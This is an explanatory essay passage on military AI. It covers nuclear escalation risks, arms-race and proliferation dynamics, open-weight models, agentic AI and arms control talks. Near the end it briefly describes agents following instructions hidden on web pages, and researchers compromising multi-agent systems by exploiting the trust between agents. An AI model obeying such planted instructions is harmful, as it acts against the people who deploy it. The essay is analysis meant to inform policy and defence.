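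Kallenborn gives two reasons why autonomy may favour the defender. A defensive weapon does not have to move and can operate in surroundings its owner knows, which makes it cheaper. The defender can also change those surroundings to confuse the attacker's machines. Attacking is harder for a robot. In Syria, for example, Russia's Uran-9 combat vehicle struggled to spot enemies more than two kilometres away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving.

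But the same technology can also help an attacker. Kallenborn notes that swarms of cheap drones may overwhelm air defences, and that governments may start wars more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. In Boulanin's volume, the air-power analyst Justin Bronk observes that American prototypes had shown by 2005 that uncrewed aircraft could work together to find and attack air-defence missiles. North Korea and Pakistan depend heavily on such defences. If they expected to lose these defences quickly, they might feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before an attacker could destroy those weapons.

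An advantage for the defender on the battlefield would not necessarily make nuclear war less likely. Better missile defence can be destabilising, because an attacker could use it to shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived its first strike. According to SIPRI's 2025 paper, greater autonomy is likely to worsen the destabilising effects of several technologies, including missile defence.

AI may help maintain stability by making arms agreements easier to verify, a use that Boulanin's volume also considers. For example, software could search satellite images for missile launchers that a state had failed to declare. But an attacker could use the same software to find launchers. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggest that states may be able to use the new technologies to restore the balance between them, but acknowledge that how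 is not yet clear.

### What SIPRI and Horowitz conclude

SIPRI's 2025 paper concludes that military AI can increase the risk of nuclear escalation even when states keep it out of their nuclear systems. Its main concerns are opaque advice to commanders and autonomous conventional weapons that can strike nuclear forces. The risk would probably differ between countries. Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes, whereas China and India typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. Large and varied arsenals will probably remain relatively secure in the near term, but smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

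Chernavskikh and Palayer base these conclusions on earlier research, reasoning and a few cases. They cite a 2024 study in which large language models often chose to escalate in fictional crises. The study shows that a model can give dangerous advice, but not that a commander would follow it. It also tested much weaker models than those developers have released since.

During its war with Russia, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response. Conventional attacks on parts of a nuclear force therefore do not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the case does not show what a government would do if it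 feared losing its entire nuclear force.

Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to settle the question empirically. On theoretical grounds, he expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more dangerous risks with AI than states that are confident in it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system seems to fit this pattern. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. This would have reassured a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike. Experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was fully deployed, so it offers limited support for a general rule.

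If Horowitz is right, the dangers Rickli describes can reinforce one another. A country that believes an enemy's AI can find its missiles has more reason to automate its own warning system, and so becomes more likely to act on a false alarm.

### Disagreements about technology and about leaders

Experiments could largely settle whether sensors can follow a submarine for weeks and whether a weapon can reach a mobile launcher before it moves. They could also measure how often warning software fails on forged or unfamiliar data, though nobody can test it on a real nuclear attack. Governments will keep many of the results secret, so independent experts may keep disagreeing after the armed forces know the answers.

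Rickli and Horowitz both recognise that algorithms can be opaque and wrong, but Horowitz gives more weight to the caution of armed forces and to leaders' desire to keep control. Whether that caution would last through a crisis depends on how people behave, which better sensors would not settle. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability Is What States Make of It* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023) compares American and Russian discussions of the subject, and its title emphasises the choices of states. Misperception involves disagreements about both the technology and leaders' behaviour, since uncertainty about the technology creates fear and leaders decide how to respond to it.

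China may offer some evidence of how states that feel vulnerable respond. According to SIPRI's 2025 paper, concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which experts expect to become more autonomous, is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. If so, fear of vulnerability has already created an incentive to build more weapons, one of the two conditions that Rickli associates with instability. The build-up does not show that China is more willing to strike first.

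## Is there an AI arms race, and can the spread of military AI be limited?

In 2019 Rickli expected an arms race in AI that would draw in smaller states and armed groups as well as the great powers. The major powers are now clearly competing, although much of the competition is commercial. AI software has spread easily, especially among hackers and fraudsters. Weapons that depend on it have spread more slowly, because they also require hardware, data and trained people.

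This is Rickli's own argument. In the public text of their 2023 chapter, Rickli and Mantellassi neither describe an arms race nor discuss proliferation.

### Why Rickli expected a race

Rickli concluded that an arms race was looming, and his main evidence came from diplomacy. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In his essay for Boulanin's volume, Rickli wrote that a group including Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had consistently blocked progress towards a ban on fully autonomous weapons, whether by treaty or political declaration.

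He also pointed to official ambitions. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to adopt autonomy faster, partly to stay ahead of adversaries who would do the same. In July 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and that September Vladimir Putin said the leader in AI would rule the world. Harvard's Belfer Center also treats 2017 as the turning point, noting that AI was far from a strategic military priority before then.

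Refusing a ban is weak evidence of an arms race, because a government may think that the existing laws of war are enough or doubt that it could check whether others were complying. Australia and South Korea have refused one, but they are American allies and are not arming against the United States. Their refusal does suggest that they want to remain free to develop what a ban would prohibit, and that diplomacy is unlikely to stop a race once it starts.

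Another essay in Boulanin's volume describes a more convincing mechanism. If one side's weapons find and attack targets faster, the other side may lose its own weapons before it can use them. The slower side can catch up by no longer requiring a person to approve each attack, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. Both sides may end up with less human control than either wanted.

Fear of falling behind can also lead a government to accept more technical risk. Suppose a state gains 10 points by deploying a system before its rival, loses 20 by deploying after it, and loses 40 if it rushes and the system fails. If both rush successfully, neither gains nor loses. A state that expects its rival to wait should rush only if the chance of failure is below 20%. If it expects the rival to rush, the threshold rises to 50%. This invented example shows how competition can make skipping tests look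 reasonable. The *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* accepts that it is rational for states to want to avoid such a disadvantage, but insists that they must not do so at the expense of international law.

### How much of the competition is military

In an arms race, rivals build up their weapons in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. In AI, companies do much of the spending, mainly to win customers. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, report that private investment in American AI totalled nearly half a trillion dollars between 2013 and 2024. The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI for AI agents are worth US$200 million each, or US$800 million together. This sum leaves out a great deal of other military spending, but the gap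 between it and private investment is still very large.

Some researchers prefer a term other than "arms race". Two 2025 papers in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence* collection have "innovation race" in their titles. The choice of term can affect policy, because a government that believes it is in an arms race may be quicker to drop safety rules it thinks are slowing it down.

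But commercial AI can quickly become military AI. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, analysed drone footage with Google's help. Google's employees protested, and in 2018 it decided not to renew the contract. The software relied on TensorFlow, a Google library that anyone may use, so the Pentagon could keep developing it without Google. By 2026 American forces were reportedly using the Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude, to select targets in the war against Iran. Claude proposed hundreds of targets, and American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Rickli and Knappe do not establish how many of those strikes followed Claude's proposals.

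Some military programmes do fit the traditional idea of an arms race. In August 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a plan to counter China's forces by fielding thousands of autonomous systems within 24 months. The programme missed that deadline.

It is also hard to tell who is ahead. China's army confirmed in January 2026 that one operator had controlled more than 200 drones in a test. In an American test, one soldier oversaw three drones that hit several targets at the same time. An outsider cannot tell which test was more impressive without knowing how much the operators did themselves or whether anyone was jamming the drones. A worried government may assume that its rival is ahead, much as nuclear powers may misjudge each other's ability to find submarines.

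Rickli and Knappe describe an "adoption race" with "arms-race-like dynamics", which is more careful than Rickli's 2019 description. They doubt that the first to deploy will necessarily win. If early systems are insecure, states that wait and learn from others' mistakes may do better.

### Mosul and the spread to armed groups

Rickli expected AI weapons to spread because new technologies, though expensive to develop, become cheap once companies sell them, and copying software costs almost nothing. He called their spread to lesser powers horizontal proliferation and their spread to non-state actors vertical proliferation. (Arms control specialists usually use "vertical proliferation" for the growth of an existing nuclear arsenal.) He thought unconventional groups would probably adopt weapons with machine learning first, because regular armies dislike unpredictable equipment.

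Rickli used the armed drone as a precedent. Armed drones first appeared during the Vietnam War, but non-state groups could not obtain the technology until the end of the 2000s. Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State have since acquired drones off the shelf. During the battle of Mosul in 2017, Islamic State dropped 40-millimetre grenades from drones onto Iraqi government positions, killing up to 30 soldiers in one week. Rickli takes this figure from a 2018 article by P. Chovil on the website War on the Rocks.

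The battle of Mosul shows that an armed group with no aircraft industry can improvise an air force from consumer goods. It provides little evidence about AI, because people flew the drones by remote control. The drones also did not stop Iraqi forces from recapturing the city in July 2017. Armed drones spread to such groups more than 30 years after the Vietnam War ended, and the growth of a civilian drone market made that possible. Armed groups may therefore get autonomous weapons soon after shops start selling drones with similar software.

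Cybercrime is better evidence that AI itself spreads, because the weapon and the target are both software and a hacker needs no factory. Rickli and Knappe describe criminals with only basic coding skills who used AI agents to develop and sell ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

Criminals and armed groups can also tolerate more failures than an army can. Suppose an AI agent must complete 20 steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will finish the task in about 36% of attempts. That is too unreliable for a general to plan an operation around, but a criminal who tried it on 100 companies could expect about 36 successes.

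### What slows the spread

Copying a model may cost almost nothing, but turning it into a useful weapon is much harder.

To recognise an enemy's aircraft, a model needs pictures of them from the right angles and in realistic conditions. Armed forces often lack such pictures, though they can sometimes improvise. Ukraine reportedly used images of Russian aircraft, including museum pieces, to train software for its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases.

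Computing power is a bigger obstacle to training large models than to running small ones. In 2025 only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and almost none were in Africa or South America. But a small model can run on a single chip carried by a drone. Rickli and Knappe cite a June 2025 report by the news site Defense Express that an autonomous Russian attack drone, the V2U, runs on a chip made by the American company Nvidia, even though the United States had restricted chip exports to Russia since 2022. Export controls are therefore more likely to slow the training of new models than to keep AI out of drones.

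People and organisations take time to adapt as well. An army has to train operators, change its tactics and find engineers who can update the software when the enemy changes its methods. In 2024 fewer than 1% of Ukraine's drones used AI, although those that did were reportedly up to four times as effective. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, so armies at peace will probably take longer to adapt. Procurement rules slow armed groups less than they slow armies, but armed groups have fewer engineers.

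### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can run and modify it on their own computers. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. This makes open-weight models the clearest route by which advanced AI could spread beyond its developers' control.

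The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so withholding a dangerous model may give defenders only that much time. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model had found and exploited weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. If open-weight models were six months behind, for example, they would match it by October. That is enough time to repair some of the most serious weaknesses, but many organisations are slow to update their software.

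This gap is much less informative about weapons. Researchers usually estimate it from benchmarks, which measure how well a model answers questions or completes tasks on a computer, not how often a drone hits a moving vehicle while the enemy is jamming it. A model with a trillion parameters also needs far more hardware than a small drone can carry, since it takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. The drone would have to contact the model by radio, and the enemy could jam the link. Drones usually rely on much smaller models that recognise images. Large open-weight models are more likely to help a weaker army write software, translate intercepted messages or plan operations.

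### What AI agents add

Rickli and Knappe define agentic AI as "autonomous systems designed to pursue complex goals with minimal human intervention". A weapon can be autonomous without being agentic. Israel's Harpy, for example, only circles over an area and attacks enemy air-defence radars. People would still set an agentic system's overall goal, such as "keep this road open", but the system could divide it into steps, choose its tools, remember what had worked and change its plan.

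The paper sorts the military uses of agents by the three functions that Rickli and Mantellassi named in 2023, and estimates when each use might arrive:

| | Analytical enabler | Force multiplier | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already demonstrated | Some abilities in experiments | Partly autonomous cyberattacks | Malware that adapts in limited ways |
| Within one to three years | Better intelligence, planning and wargames | Writing military software; fully autonomous cyberattacks | Autonomous influence operations |
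| After more than three years | | Weapons that carry out whole missions; physical defence; teams of humans and agents in combat | Fully adaptive malware; decentralised swarms; help with biological weapons |

Some of these estimates may be too cautious. Rickli and Knappe cite a finding by METR, which tests AI models, that the length of programming task a model can complete doubled about every seven months. Three years at that rate is about five doublings, enough to go from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks. Software uses such as cyberattacks should therefore arrive sooner than estimated. Swarms also depend on secure communication and battery power, which may improve more slowly.

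Agents also make existing weaknesses of AI more dangerous, because they act on their mistakes. For instance, an attacker can hide instructions on a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. In one study, researchers compromised every multi-agent system they tested by exploiting the trust between agents. Agents may also trigger one another's actions. Rickli and Knappe compare this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to briefly wipe out about US$1 trillion in value. An army can reduce these risks by restricting what its agents may do, but it then loses some of the speed that made them attractive.

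The paper keeps the chapter's three functions but changes the emphasis of Rickli's 2019 argument about proliferation. He and Knappe still think little stops criminals and terrorists from misusing commercial tools, but they now also expect shortages of computing power, energy and infrastructure to limit the spread of advanced agents. They warn that the few states with the best systems could become more powerful. These views are compatible because a group that can't train an agent or build a swarm can still download an agent and use it for hacking.

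### What the authors want, and where talks stand

In 2019 Rickli called for new forms of arms control that would cover both conventional and nuclear weapons and address the spread of military AI to smaller states and armed groups. By 2026 he and Knappe thought that even a ban on agentic AI in autonomous weapons was unlikely, because of rivalry between states and the technology's civilian uses. They want governments to set conditions for buying AI agents, keep people in charge of them and share information. They also want armed forces to try to break their own systems before deploying them, and policymakers to agree on definitions, standardise tests and report incidents.

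A state could do most of this by itself, but it would be harder to convince it that its rivals were doing the same. Rickli and Knappe do not explain how it could check, and without a check it still has a reason to rush.

Researchers disagree even about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon. One contributor to Boulanin's volume includes the Harpy, while Rickli and Knappe write that nobody has yet documented a weapon with every autonomous feature. Depending on the definition, a ban would cover weapons that armies already own or might cover nothing in service.

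Mantellassi's colleagues at UNIDIR are working on more modest measures. UNIDIR's *AI international security* (2023) discusses confidence-building measures, which states use to reduce mistrust or prevent escalation. For example, a state might warn its neighbours before testing autonomous boats near their waters. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ten-step road map for governing military AI. In June 2026 the institute added a set of realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, listed in UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence and autonomy*. Governments can use them to compare how they would apply the laws of war to the same attack.

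No treaty in force specifically limits autonomous weapons. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on confidence building measures around artificial intelligence*, links the deadlock over military AI to the technology's rapid development, its civilian uses and its effect on states' strategic calculations. The Geneva talks also work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that talks on autonomous weapons expanded to UN headquarters in New York in 2025. The secretary-general published a first report on military AI that year, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026.

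The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI more broadly. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. GC REAIM, an expert commission launched at the first summit, published its guidance in *Responsible by Design* (2025). The summits can produce shared principles but not binding law.

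The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, so the states that block a ban in Geneva could not veto one there, though they could still refuse to join. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated this way, and no nuclear-armed state has signed it.
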